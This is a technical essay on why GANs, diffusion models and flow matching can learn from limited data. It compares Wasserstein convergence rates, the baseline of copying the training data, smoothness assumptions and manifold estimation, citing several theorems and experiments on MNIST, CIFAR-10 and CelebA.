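A program that stores the 60,000 MNIST digits and returns one at random needs no discriminator or training. Its output follows the empirical distribution μ̂_n, so its W1 distance from the true distribution is the sampling error, of order n^(−1/d). Apart from Chae's, the theorems for low-dimensional data described so far guarantee no better rate for a GAN. The bound of Schreuder and colleagues includes the sampling error twice, so it gives a GAN a weaker guarantee than the program has.

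Schreuder and colleagues raise this problem, calling the empirical distribution "pointless" as a generative model because it yields nothing new. They require generated samples to differ from the training samples, but add that this requirement is perhaps the hardest to translate into statistical language. Any distribution with a density satisfies it formally, because its total variation distance from the empirical distribution μ̂_n is 1. However, a program that adds invisible random noise to every pixel of a stored digit also satisfies it in this sense, even though its output is nearly a copy.

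Some of the proofs, such as that of Huang and colleagues, rely on generators that copy the training points. Dahal and colleagues object to this and instead construct a generator that spreads the noise over the whole manifold. However, their theorem about training does not show that training finds this generator. Training picks the generator in the class that is closest to the sample, and their class is so large that the theorem does not rule out one that nearly copies the sample.

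Chakraborty and Bartlett, who also use generators that nearly copy the training data in one theorem, conclude that such a GAN roughly achieves the best possible rate. If that is right, copying is optimal too, because of the class of distributions over which they take the worst case.

### Why copying is hard to beat

We can place 2n points in a d-dimensional cube, arranged in n pairs, with every point at least δ from all the others, where δ is about (2n)^(−1/d). For each pair, we toss a coin to decide which point has probability 1/n and which has probability 0.

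In n draws, a given pair receives no sample with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.37. The data then give no information about that pair's coin, so any method can only guess. A wrong guess leaves a mass of 1/n at least δ from where it belongs, and splitting the mass between the two points is no better on average. The expected W1 error of any method is therefore at least about 0.37 × δ/2 = 0.18δ, which is of order n^(−1/d).

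Chakraborty and Bartlett's lower bound, mentioned earlier for W1, covers test functions of any smoothness β up to d/2. Any method has a worst-case error of at least order n^(−β/s), for every s below d, over all distributions on the unit cube whose upper Wasserstein dimension is at most d. Copying roughly matches this bound because the class includes distributions like the coin tosses, in which the observed points give no information about the unobserved ones.

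The class is too broad even for the rate n^(−1/d). Any distribution on finitely many points has an upper Wasserstein dimension of 2 for W1, however the points are arranged, so the pairs can be spread through all 784 dimensions and still belong to the class. For each n, the worst case is therefore of order n^(−1/D). This doesn't contradict Chakraborty and Bartlett's upper bound, which applies to one distribution at a time and only from a sample size that depends on the distribution. A minimax rate has to hold for the whole class at the same n.

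The claim holds for a stricter class of distributions, in which, for every r between 0 and 1, at most C·r^(−d) balls of radius r cover the data, with the same C for all distributions. This condition excludes the pairs spread through 784 dimensions but not those in a d-dimensional cube. For d above 2, the lower bound and the error of copying are then both of order n^(−1/d), so low dimension at every scale is not enough to make a GAN's error shrink faster than that of copying.

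### Keeping the generator away from the data

One response is to forbid copying. Schreuder and colleagues allow only generators that are smooth maps of a cube. The output of such a map is connected, so it cannot consist of n separate points.

This excludes exact copies but not near-copies. Suppose the data are any n numbers between 0 and 1, and the generator has one noise coordinate. As the noise increases, the output stays at each data point for a while, then moves to the next larger one. These moves cover a total distance of at most 1, so with a slope of 10 they take up at most a tenth of the noise. The generator therefore returns a training point at least 90 per cent of the time, however large n is.

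The generator can copy the training images because it is flat where it outputs them. Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution*, rule out flat stretches by requiring a left inverse, a map h from images back to noise with h(g(u)) = u for every noise vector u. They also limit the slope of h to a constant K. Two noise vectors a distance r apart must then produce images at least r/K apart, so the outputs cannot bunch up around the training images.

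They prove that for every distribution Q on the n training images,

W1(P_g, Q) ≥ 1 / (2K·(1 + (2Vn)^(1/d))),

where V is the volume of the d-dimensional ball of radius 1. To see where the rate comes from, apply h to both distributions. It turns P_g back into the uniform distribution on the d-dimensional cube, and Q into a distribution on at most n points of that cube. We know that these are at least of order n^(−1/d) apart. Since h stretches distances by at most K, the original distributions are at least 1/K times as far apart.

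The bound holds for every Q, including the one we get by moving each generated image to its nearest training image, so it is also a lower bound on the average distance from a generated image to the nearest training image. For d = 14 and n = 60,000, it is 0.155/K. Random noise vectors in the 14-dimensional cube are about 1.5 apart and MNIST digits are about 10 apart, so a generator that stretched all distances equally would have K = 1.5/10 = 0.15. Generated digits would then be, on average, at least 1 away from the nearest training digit, which is a tenth of the typical distance between digits.

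If the true generator has slope at most L and a left inverse with slope at most K, the expected W1 error is still at most of order L·√d·n^(−1/d), as in the theorem of Schreuder and colleagues. This also explains the words "maximum deviation" in the title. A generator within order n^(−1/d) of the truth is also within that order of the sample, because the sample is that close to the truth.

However, the two guarantees together still allow something close to copying. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.036 is added to every pixel of a stored MNIST digit, the total length of the noise is about 1. The result is as far from the training digits as the bound requires, but it looks like a training digit with faint static. The distribution of these noisy copies is at most 1 farther from the true distribution than the stored digits are, and the sampling error on this scale could be nearly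 3. In terms of rates, the noisy copies are as accurate and as far from the sample as the output of the invertible generator.

Requiring a left inverse h also restricts the data. The generator must use every noise coordinate, because h could not recover one that was ignored, so the latent dimension can no longer be set above d to be safe. Data on a set that crosses itself or has separate pieces can satisfy the assumptions only approximately. If the data distribution is within σ of one that satisfies them exactly, the error bound grows by 5σ.

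For training, Vardanyan and colleagues replace the strict requirement with a penalty. A third network is trained to recover the noise vector from the generated image, and λ times its average squared error is added to the generator's objective. If λ is large enough, the theorem still guarantees half the original distance from the sample. For d = 14 and n = 60,000, any λ of at least 59/K is large enough.

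They tested values of λ from 0 to 8 on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on points scattered around a spiral. At K = 0.15 the theorem would require a λ of nearly 400, so it probably doesn't cover these experiments. The penalty made the generators nearly invertible, and the pictures looked as good as before. On CIFAR-10 the inception score, a measure of image quality based on a classifier, hardly changed. But the penalty did not make the output more novel, because the ordinary Wasserstein GAN had already shown no sign of copying. Training in these tests evidently did not produce the copying generators used in the proofs, though researchers have found other generative models, particularly diffusion models, reproducing training images.

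### What smoothness adds

A stricter standard is an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/d). No lookup table of n points can meet it when the data have a density on a d-dimensional manifold, because Weed and Bach's lower bound applies to every distribution on n points. Noisy copies at a distance of order n^(−1/d) are not guaranteed to meet it either. A generator that does meet it must be far from the training data. On the flat 14-dimensional cube, for example, every distribution on 60,000 points is at least 0.44 from the truth, so by the triangle inequality a generator with an error of 0.06 is at least 0.38 from every such distribution.

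As the coin tosses show, such a generator needs some connection between the places where data have appeared and the places where they have not. A density with smoothness α provides one, because the number of samples in one region helps to predict the number in neighboring regions.

The gain follows from the earlier argument that moves mass in stages, from large cells to small ones. Copying continues down to cells that hold about one sample each. We now stop at a larger width h and fill in each cell using smoothness:

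1. Down to width h, the sampling error is the one calculated earlier, about h·√(h^(−d)/n) for d above 2.
2. Within cells, a polynomial matches a density of smoothness α to within about h^α. Mass in that proportion is in the wrong place, by a distance of about h, which adds h^(α+1).
3. The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(2α+d)), and both are then of order n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)).

No method can improve on this rate. At that width, a cell contains about n·h^d samples, and this number fluctuates by a proportion of about 1/√(n·h^d), which equals h^α. A smooth density can have bumps of this height and width, and they can't be distinguished from random fluctuations in the data.

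For test functions of smoothness β, the distance h becomes h^β, and the minimax rate is

n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)), or n^(−1/2) if that is slower.

Tengyuan Liang, and separately Shashank Singh and colleagues, proved such rates for densities on the full cube, with D in place of d. Their estimators resemble GANs but compare the generated distribution with a smoothed version of the sample instead of the sample itself.

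The following table gives the W1 error factor for n = 60,000, omitting constants. The α = 0 row shows the rate achieved by copying the training data.

| Smoothness α | Error factor, dimension 14 | Error factor, dimension 784 | Samples for an error of 0.1, dimension 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 10^14 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 10^6 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 10^4 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 1,200 |

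Smoothness and low dimension are both necessary here. With α = 5, the factor is 0.06 in 14 dimensions but 0.92 in 784. Smoothness alone would give 0.06 in 784 dimensions only if α were 390. With α = 5 in 14 dimensions, 10,000 images would be enough for an error of 0.1, so a data set the size of MNIST looks adequate.

These figures assume, though, that the density of handwritten digits is simple enough for a single polynomial to approximate nearly all of it. For α = 5, d = 14 and n = 60,000, the cell width h is 0.63, almost two thirds of the width of the data, so the estimator is practically fitting one polynomial to the entire density. Even cells half as wide as the data would require 2^24, or about 17 million, images. A polynomial of degree 4 in 14 variables has 3,060 coefficients, which 60,000 MNIST images might be enough to determine if the density is that simple. However, α = 5 is an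 illustration, not an estimate for MNIST, and with cells this wide the constants matter as much as the exponent.

### Smoothing along an unknown manifold

Smoothing the sample is straightforward when the data fill the cube. When the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, ordinary smoothing spreads mass in all D directions, including off the manifold. The estimator has to smooth along the manifold instead, and it must learn where the manifold is from the same data.

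Tang and Yang (2022), in *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses*, worked out the cost. (An adversarial loss is another name for an IPM.) They assume that the data lie on a bounded d-dimensional manifold without edges, such as the surface of a sphere, and that the density on it stays above a positive constant. Let κ be the smoothness of the manifold. The density's smoothness α can be at most κ − 1, because the density is measured against surface area, and that already uses up one derivative of the charts. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax rate is the slowest of three:

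- n^(−1/2), the usual rate for averages.
- n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)), the rate for a density of smoothness α on a known d-dimensional domain.
- n^(−κβ/d), the cost of locating the manifold.

The exponents do not involve D. The third term comes from the gaps between samples, which are about n^(−1/d) wide. Across a gap of that width, a surface of smoothness κ can differ from its best polynomial approximation by about n^(−κ/d), and a test function of smoothness β up to 1 can change by the β-th power of that difference.

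For W1, the third term, which comes from not knowing the manifold, is never the slowest, so it does not slow the overall rate. With α = 5, κ = 6 and d = 14, it is 0.009, compared with 0.06 for the density term. Rougher test functions are more sensitive to a generator slightly off the manifold. For β = 1/4, the manifold term is 0.31 and the density term is 0.09. As β goes to 0, the distance approaches total variation, for which Tang and Yang show that no estimator converges.

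Their estimator randomly divides the data into two halves and works in three steps:

1. Cover the region containing the data with small balls. In each ball, use the first half of the data to fit one map from images to d coordinates and another map back, with the smallest squared reconstruction error. This locates the manifold.
2. Use the second half to estimate the true average of every test function. For the coarse part of the function, average over the reconstructed images. For the fine part, use a smoothed distribution in the d coordinates. Then correct for the difference between each image and its reconstruction, using the derivatives of the test function.
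3. Find the mixture of generators, one for each ball, whose averages are closest to these estimates for the worst test function.

The estimator uses several generators, so it can handle a sphere, which a single chart cannot cover. Tang and Yang also describe a version that doesn't require knowing d, α or κ in advance.

Only the last step resembles a GAN. The procedure is infeasible on images because the second step has to expand every Hölder function on D-dimensional space into wavelets, which are small localised waves of different widths. For smooth test functions, it also needs their derivatives. The hard part of the estimation is finished before the adversarial step, which only converts the estimated averages into something that can generate samples.

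Tang and Yang consider the smoothing essential. Without it, the sampling error for d above 2β is of order n^(−β/d), up to a logarithmic factor, however smooth the density is. The usual proofs add this error to the GAN's bound, so the bound can't be better than the rate for copying the training data. But Schreuder and colleagues already suspected that their bound could be improved, since the sampling error doesn't reflect the structure of the true distribution.

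### A GAN with the optimal rate

*Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard, 2023) showed that a GAN can reach the faster rate while comparing its output with the raw, unsmoothed training images. The GAN's generator and discriminator both come from deliberately limited classes of networks.

Their true generator maps uniform noise on a d-dimensional torus (a cube with opposite faces joined) to images, and it has smoothness α + 1. Their first theorem assumes nothing else, so the data may lie on a set with corners and crossings, and individual images may have positive probability. For test functions of smoothness β between 1 and α + 1, the GAN's error is of order n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)) or n^(−1/2), whichever is slower, up to logarithmic factors.

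This closes the gap between Chae's rate and the lower bound. In the earlier example of a generator with smoothness 2 and 14 variables, Chae's GAN had an error factor of 0.29, while the lower bound was 0.25. With α = 1, the new rate is n^(−1/8), which is 0.25 here. But the theorem uses the same kind of discriminator as Chae's GAN, with one test function for each pair of generators in a fine grid, and Stéphanovitch and colleagues accept that it is just as impractical.

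Their main theorem uses neural networks for both the generator and the discriminator, but it requires stronger assumptions. The true generator must never map two noise vectors to the same point, its output must be a manifold whose reach is at least some constant, and it must not shrink any direction by more than a fixed factor. Like the left inverse of Vardanyan and colleagues, these conditions prevent the generator from bunching its output around a few points. They also exclude data that lie in separate pieces or on a sphere, because a torus cannot be mapped onto those shapes without tearing or folding.

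The proof trains the discriminator on very smooth test functions, with β = α + 1, and then converts the result into a W1 bound. A wave on a circle shows how the conversion works. Compare the uniform density with the density 1 + a·sin(2πkx), which has k ripples of height a. Ignoring constants:

- For the density to have smoothness α, the height a can be at most k^(−α).
- The best test function of smoothness β is a wave with the same k ripples and a height of k^(−β), so it shows a difference of a·k^(−β).
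- At the largest allowed height, the difference is k^(−(α+β)). For α = 5 and k = 2, that is 1/64 in W1, where β = 1, but only 1/2,048 for β = 6.

The two differences determine each other, since 1/64 is 1/2,048 raised to the power 6/11. Stéphanovitch and colleagues prove a general relation of this kind. If two generators satisfy the conditions of the main theorem, their distance for smoothness β is at most their distance for smoothness α + 1, raised to the power (α+β)/(2α+1), up to constants and logarithmic factors. For α = 5, d = 14 and n = 60,000, the GAN's error for β = 6 is of order n^(−11/24), or 0.0065. Raising this to the power 6/11 gives the W1 error of 0.06 in the table. The same trained GAN achieves the optimal rate for every β from 1 to α + 1.

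Copying violates this relation. The W1 distance between 1,000 evenly spaced points on the circle and the uniform distribution is of order 1/1,000, but the averages of a test function of smoothness 6 under the two distributions differ by only about 10^(−18). The discriminator can therefore hardly distinguish a set of points from a smooth distribution. This insensitivity was a defect in the previous section, but it is useful here, where the conditions on the generator exclude distributions on finitely many points, because the generator gains almost nothing by imitating individual training points.

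This reverses the advice about network size that followed from Huang and colleagues' analysis. In the bound of Stéphanovitch and colleagues, the statistical error grows with the size of both the generator and discriminator classes. To reach the optimal rate, the logarithm of each class's covering number must be at most of order n^(d/(2α+d)), or about 600 for α = 5, d = 14 and n = 60,000. With smaller classes, the GAN also needs only n noise draws, which is 60,000 for MNIST, instead of the 10^268 or more in earlier theorems.

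The result is closer to the GANs people train than Tang and Yang's estimator is, but it still differs from them in its networks and assumptions. It uses the standard objective, but its networks consist of blocks that imitate wavelets, with limits on the weight of each block, and they use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and the conversion to W1 requires the trained generator to satisfy the conditions on reach and shrinkage, which ordinary training does not enforce.

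Stéphanovitch and colleagues call their network classes tractable, unlike the discriminators of their first theorem, but these classes are still impractical for images. A wavelet basis on D-dimensional space has 2^D − 1 kinds of wavelet, about 10^236 for MNIST, so no one could write out a discriminator in the full basis. One of the omitted factors, the fourth power of a logarithm in the conversion inequality, is about 57 at an error of 0.06. It alone would raise the guaranteed error from 0.06 to 3.7, roughly the length of the diagonal of a 14-dimensional unit cube.

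## Tests of the explanation: trained GANs, diffusion models and flow matching

The guarantees for GANs either assume perfect training or add an optimisation error, which Huang and colleagues write as ε_opt. If the generator is flexible enough to copy the sample, the minimum of the objective is zero, so ε_opt equals the neural net distance between the generated images and the sample.

Training does not reveal how large ε_opt is. The objective is a maximum over all discriminators, but developers see only the score gap of the current discriminator, which can be far below the maximum. A small gap may mean the generator is good or the discriminator is poor.

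### Training without an optimal discriminator

A small example shows how training can miss a solution that exists. Suppose all the data are at 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator scores x as wx, so the objective is −wθ. If both take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, w changes by −0.1θ and θ changes by 0.1w. Each step then increases w² + θ² by 1 per cent, so the pair (w, θ) spirals slowly away from the solution at w = θ = 0. If the discriminator instead used the best w between −1 and 1 before every generator step, θ would move straight towards 0.

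In larger networks, the same kind of chase can cause mode collapse, in which the generator concentrates on a few kinds of image that the current discriminator scores highly. When the discriminator learns to score them lower, the generator may switch to a few other kinds instead of covering all the kinds in the data.

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021), Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues tested how close a discriminator comes to the maximum that defines W1. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and computed the exact W1 distance between them, 41.21 in their pixel units. They then trained a discriminator with a gradient penalty for 300,000 updates and divided its score gap by the steepest slope they observed. The result was about a tenth of the true distance, and changing the penalty, batch size, learning rate or architecture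 did not fix this.

The task was easier than real training, where the discriminator typically gets at most ten updates before the generator changes. High dimension was also not the only cause of the error. When Stanczuk and colleagues trained a GAN on eight clusters in the plane, the true W1 distance ended up 6.92 times the discriminator's estimate.

Stanczuk and colleagues found that a better estimate of W1 led to worse images on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They compared the gradient penalty with the c-transform, which calculates the scores for one batch of images from the scores for the other batch and the distances between images. The c-transform closely matched the W1 distance between batches but produced blurry faces. The gradient penalty produced realistic faces, although it estimated this distance poorly.

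The explanation is that real images do not minimise the distance to a small batch. Suppose the data are uniform between 0 and 1, and we choose one number to be as close as possible, on average, to a random data point. Another random data point is 1/3 away on average, but the midpoint is only 1/4 away. For faces, the counterpart of the midpoint is a blurry average of many faces. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a batch of these averages, computed as cluster centres, was closer to the data in W1 than a batch of real images.

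Eliminating this problem would take an impractically large number of samples. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of samples, of sizes up to 10,000, from the same 20-dimensional normal distribution and measured the W1 distance between them. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that reaching a distance of 0.1 would take more than 10^20 samples, and 0.01 more than 10^40. This agrees with the rate n^(−1/20), under which dividing the error by 10 takes 10^20 times as many samples.

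The theory of the sampling error therefore describes these samples well, but trained Wasserstein GANs don't minimise the distance used in that theory. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute the success of these GANs to the limit on the discriminator's slope, which also helps GANs with other objectives. They also cite a large comparison in which the original GAN did about as well as the Wasserstein version once its settings were well chosen.

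### How many different images a GAN produces

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested for mode collapse using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. In general, s draws from N equally likely images contain a repeat with probability of about 1 − exp(−s²/(2N)), so repeats become likely when s is near √N. The test has three steps:

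1. Generate s images and let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
2. Inspect these pairs by eye for near-duplicates.
3. Repeat with new batches. If about half of them contain a duplicate, estimate the number of distinct images as s².

For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN trained on CelebA, batches of about 400 faces were enough to find duplicates. That suggests the model produces at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. ALI, a bidirectional GAN, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million. On CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang tested Stacked GAN one class at a time. The batch size needed ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for birds and ships. By the same estimate, the model produced only about 2,500 distinct cars, although the data set contains 6,000.

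These numbers can be too low if the generator produces a few images very often and many others rarely. A single image with a probability of 10 per cent would cause repeats in batches of 20, however varied the rest were. But such unevenness would also be a failure to learn the distribution.

Arora and Zhang also varied the size of DCGAN's discriminator with the other settings fixed. The estimated number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This fits the earlier argument that a discriminator with few weights can't distinguish a varied distribution from a modest number of images. However, Arora and Zhang call the experiment crude.

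Arora and Zhang compared the repeated images with the nearest training images and found them clearly different, so the repeated images were not copies. Vardanyan and colleagues' Wasserstein GAN showed no sign of copying either. Checking selected images by eye can't rule out occasional copying, but the main failure here was a lack of variety.

Low variety in a GAN's output is compatible with a W1 guarantee of order n^(−1/d). Stanczuk and colleagues estimate that CelebA has an intrinsic dimension of around 20. N^(−1/20) is 0.55 for 160,000 images, 0.54 for the 200,000 training images and 0.50 for a million, so this rate hardly distinguishes a collapsed GAN from a copy of the whole training set. The faster rate for smooth densities does distinguish them, because with smoothness α = 5 it gives 0.087 for 200,000 training images, which a generator with only 160,000 distinct faces could not reach.

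These results all concern early GANs. A year later, *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) reported about 60,000 distinct faces from 20,000 training images, at 128 by 128 pixels instead of 32 by 32. It also measured similarity with a face-recognition network instead of pixel distance, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Varying the dimension directly

The most direct test would be to train GANs on data sets with different intrinsic dimensions but the same number of pixels, then compare how fast the error falls as n grows. Few such experiments exist, and the best-controlled one used classifiers rather than GANs.

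Pope and colleagues used BigGAN to make pictures of basenjis and beagles with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free noise coordinates, all with 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels. They then trained networks to tell the two breeds apart. With more free coordinates, the networks needed more pictures to reach a given test error. Changing the number of pixels while keeping the free coordinates fixed hardly changed the number of pictures needed. This supports the theory of regression and classification, but it is less direct evidence about GANs, which have to learn the whole distribution rather than only a boundary between two breeds.

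*Generative adversarial learning with optimal input dimension and its adaptive generator architecture* (2024) varied the number l of noise coordinates fed to a GAN's generator and found a much larger error with one coordinate than with several. This fits the earlier calculation that a generator with too few inputs has to be extremely steep, but the experiment didn't measure how the error depends on the dimension of the data.

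*Statistical Mechanics of Min-Max Problems* (2024) still described the effect of training set size on a GAN's performance as unresolved. It analyzes a minimal model of a GAN in which n grows in proportion to the ambient dimension. The rates discussed here keep that dimension fixed as n grows, so the analysis doesn't test their exponent.

### The place of GANs in 2026

GANs are no longer the leading method for generating images. According to *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (October 2026), the field has decisively moved from models with a single generator to diffusion models and related methods. Adversarial training can still be used as a component, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues mention work from 2022 that combines it with the gradual noising of diffusion models. GANs are also still faster, because they produce an image in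 one pass through the generator, while a standard diffusion model may take 1,000 steps.

If low intrinsic dimension explains how GANs learn from so few images, it should help the newer models too.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a forward process gradually shrinks each image and adds normal noise until almost nothing of the image is left. With the simplest schedule, an image X_0 becomes, at time t,

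X_t = e^(−t)·X_0 + √(1 − e^(−2t))·Z,

where Z is standard normal noise in all D coordinates. A network sees X_t and t and learns to predict Z with the smallest squared error. Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − e^(−2t)) gives the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the density, which points towards more probable images. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards in small steps. Each step follows the score and adds a little fresh noise.

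Flow matching uses a simpler path, a straight line from a noise vector X_0 to a training image X_1. The path is X_t = (1 − t)·X_0 + t·X_1, and its velocity is X_1 − X_0. Many such lines pass near any given point, and a network learns their average velocity there, again by minimising a squared error. Generation starts from new noise and follows the learned velocity from t = 0 to t = 1, usually without adding noise along the way.

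Neither method has a discriminator. Both replace the contest between two networks with regression.

### Guarantees for the newer models

Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, proved a guarantee for diffusion models in the Wasserstein-p distance, W_p. To compute W_p between two distributions, take the smallest possible average of the p-th power of the distance moved when transporting mass from one to the other, then take the p-th root. The guarantee requires only that the average of |X|^q be finite for some q greater than both 2 and p, so the data need not be bounded or have a density.

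Up to logarithmic factors, the expected error is at most of order n^(−1/s) for every s above a new version of the upper Wasserstein dimension. For W1, the original definition lets a share ε^(s/(s − 2)) of the probability stay uncovered. The new definition raises this share to the power q/(q − 1), which is 1.5 for q = 3. This makes the share smaller, because unbounded data can include very distant points, and moving them can add a lot to the W1 distance. The two definitions converge as q grows.

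The proof splits the error into the same sampling error as in the GAN bounds and several others. These come from stopping the forward process before only noise is left, the network's error in estimating the score, using finitely many steps, stopping the reverse process early and cutting off extreme outputs. With suitable choices, the other errors are no larger than the sampling error, up to logarithmic factors.

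The October paper, by the same three authors, proves a similar result for flow matching. It assumes only that the data lie in the unit cube, and it bounds the error with high probability instead of on average. For W1, the bound is of order

n^(−1/s) + √(log(1/ξ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − ξ. For 60,000 images and ξ = 0.01, the second term is only 0.009, compared with 0.46 for the first when s = 14.

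As in Huang and colleagues' theorem for GANs, a perfectly trained model in either of these theorems would copy the training data. For flow matching along straight lines, the velocity that minimises the training error has an explicit formula:

v(x, t) = (a(x, t) − x)/(1 − t),

where a(x, t) is a weighted average of the training images x_i with weights proportional to exp(−|x − t·x_i|²/(2(1 − t)²)). As t approaches 1, nearly all the weight goes to one training image, and the path ends there. The rate n^(−1/s) is therefore again the rate of copying.

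Fu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds*, obtained a faster rate under stronger assumptions. They assume that the data lie on a smooth manifold without edges and with positive reach, and that the density has smoothness α and stays above a positive constant. For d above 2, the W1 error of their diffusion estimator is of order n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)) up to logarithmic factors, the same rate that Stéphanovitch and colleagues proved for GANs. The network trains on the usual squared error but is too small to learn the score of the individual training images. Its size grows only as n^(d/(2α+d)), apart from factors that depend on D and the shape of the manifold.

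The following table compares these results with the GAN bounds for W1 or Hölder test functions with β = 1. It omits logarithmic factors, and s can be any number above the relevant Wasserstein dimension.

| Model and theorem | Main assumption about the data | Rate | Ambient dimension D in the network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, Huang and colleagues (2022) | Bounded set of Minkowski dimension d | n^(−1/d) | In the exponent of n |
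| GAN, Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024) | Unit cube, smooth true generator | n^(−1/s) | Discriminator is not a network |
| GAN, Stéphanovitch and colleagues (2023) | Smooth, reversible true generator | n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)) | In the constants |
| Diffusion, Chakraborty and colleagues | Finite average of \|X\|^q | n^(−1/s) | In the exponent of n |
| Diffusion, Fu and colleagues | Smooth manifold and density | n^(−(α+1)/(2α+d)) | A power of D that grows with d |
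| Flow matching, *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* | Unit cube | n^(−1/s) | In the exponent of n |

The ambient dimension D reappears in the theory of diffusion models and flow matching for much the same reason that it appears in a GAN's discriminator. Noisy images fill all D dimensions, so the general proofs approximate the score or velocity throughout a D-dimensional box. For MNIST, with straight-line paths and error measured in W1, the formula in the flow-matching theorem requires a network with about n^956, or 10^4566, weights, compared with about 10^268 for the discriminator in Huang and colleagues' GAN theorem.

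Fu and colleagues avoid this by treating strong and weak noise separately. When the noise is strong, the network divides the manifold into small, nearly flat cells. When it is weak, the network finds the nearest point on the manifold by starting from a few fixed points and improving the guess in d local coordinates. The network's size is then polynomial in D if the shape of the manifold is well behaved, but the power of D grows with d. If that power were d, the factor for MNIST would be 784^14, or about 3 × 10^40.

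### Experiments with 10 and 100 dimensions

In both of their papers, Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett report an experiment based on Pope and colleagues' method. They used BigGAN to make 11,000 pictures each of basenjis, soap bubbles and goldfish, with either 10 or 100 free noise coordinates, and reduced them to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels. They then trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 pictures and used the FID to compare the output with held-out pictures, repeating the comparison ten times.

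For both diffusion and flow matching, the FID was consistently lower with 10 free coordinates than with 100, and the gap widened slightly as the training set size n grew. The theory predicts that the gap widens, because ten times as much data multiplies n^(−1/10) by 0.79 but n^(−1/100) by 0.98.

The experiments are only weak tests of the exponent. The FID measures something different from W1, and neither paper fits an exponent to the results. All the pictures had the same number of pixels, so the experiments can't show that this number is irrelevant. Every model trained for 50 passes through its data in batches of 64, so models with more data also trained longer, with about 800 updates for 1,000 pictures and 7,850 for 10,000. The set of pictures made with 100 free coordinates may also have fewer than 100 dimensions, since BigGAN can flatten some of those coordinates.

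### The source of the shared rate

The favourable exponent probably doesn't come from adversarial training, since GANs, diffusion models and flow matching all reach n^(−1/s) under suitable conditions, and so does copying the training data. The proofs share the sampling error, which depends on the data and the distance used to compare distributions, not on how the model learned. The choice of distance matters because in total variation, for example, copying never gets closer to a distribution with a density as the sample grows. The faster rate for smooth densities isn't specific to GANs either, since Fu and colleagues' diffusion estimator and Tang and Yang's procedure also reach it.

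By the same reasoning, the exponent can't explain why diffusion models overtook GANs. Training is a more likely reason. Diffusion models learn by regression, which can't cycle the way a GAN's generator and discriminator can. The theory hasn't confirmed this, because Chakraborty and colleagues and the flow-matching paper both leave out the error from imperfect training, which they describe as hard to control.

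### Exactly thin distributions

The models also differ in the kind of distribution they produce. A GAN's output has at most as many dimensions as its noise, so BigGAN's 128 noise coordinates produce a set of at most 128 dimensions in the 49,152-dimensional space of 128-by-128 colour pictures. The set may be slightly misplaced, but small shifts change the W1 distance only slightly.

A diffusion model has noise in all D directions until the very end of the reverse process. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that the score must become infinite at that point, because the last steps have to move points onto the thin set in almost no time. For a flat 14-dimensional set in 784 dimensions and noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the score typically has a magnitude of about √770/σ, which is about 2,800 for σ = 0.01 and 28,000 for σ = 0.001. Developers therefore usually stop slightly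 early and accept a little leftover noise.

In the theorems, this noise disappears slowly as n grows. Chakraborty and colleagues stop at time n^(−2/d), which is 0.21 for MNIST with d = 14. With the simplest schedule, the noise left in every pixel would have a standard deviation of 0.58, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. The total noise would be about 16, more than the typical distance of 10 between two digits. In practice, developers stop much later in the reverse process, when the noise is barely visible.

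Flow matching usually adds no noise during generation, but its velocity can also become infinite near the end. In 2024, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues knew of no formal analysis of flow matching for data on an unknown manifold, though they conjectured that it could learn such data. The October 2026 guarantee covers such data, but only for a sampler that adds noise at every step and stops early. That paper's experiment used the ordinary sampler without added noise, which the theorem does not cover.
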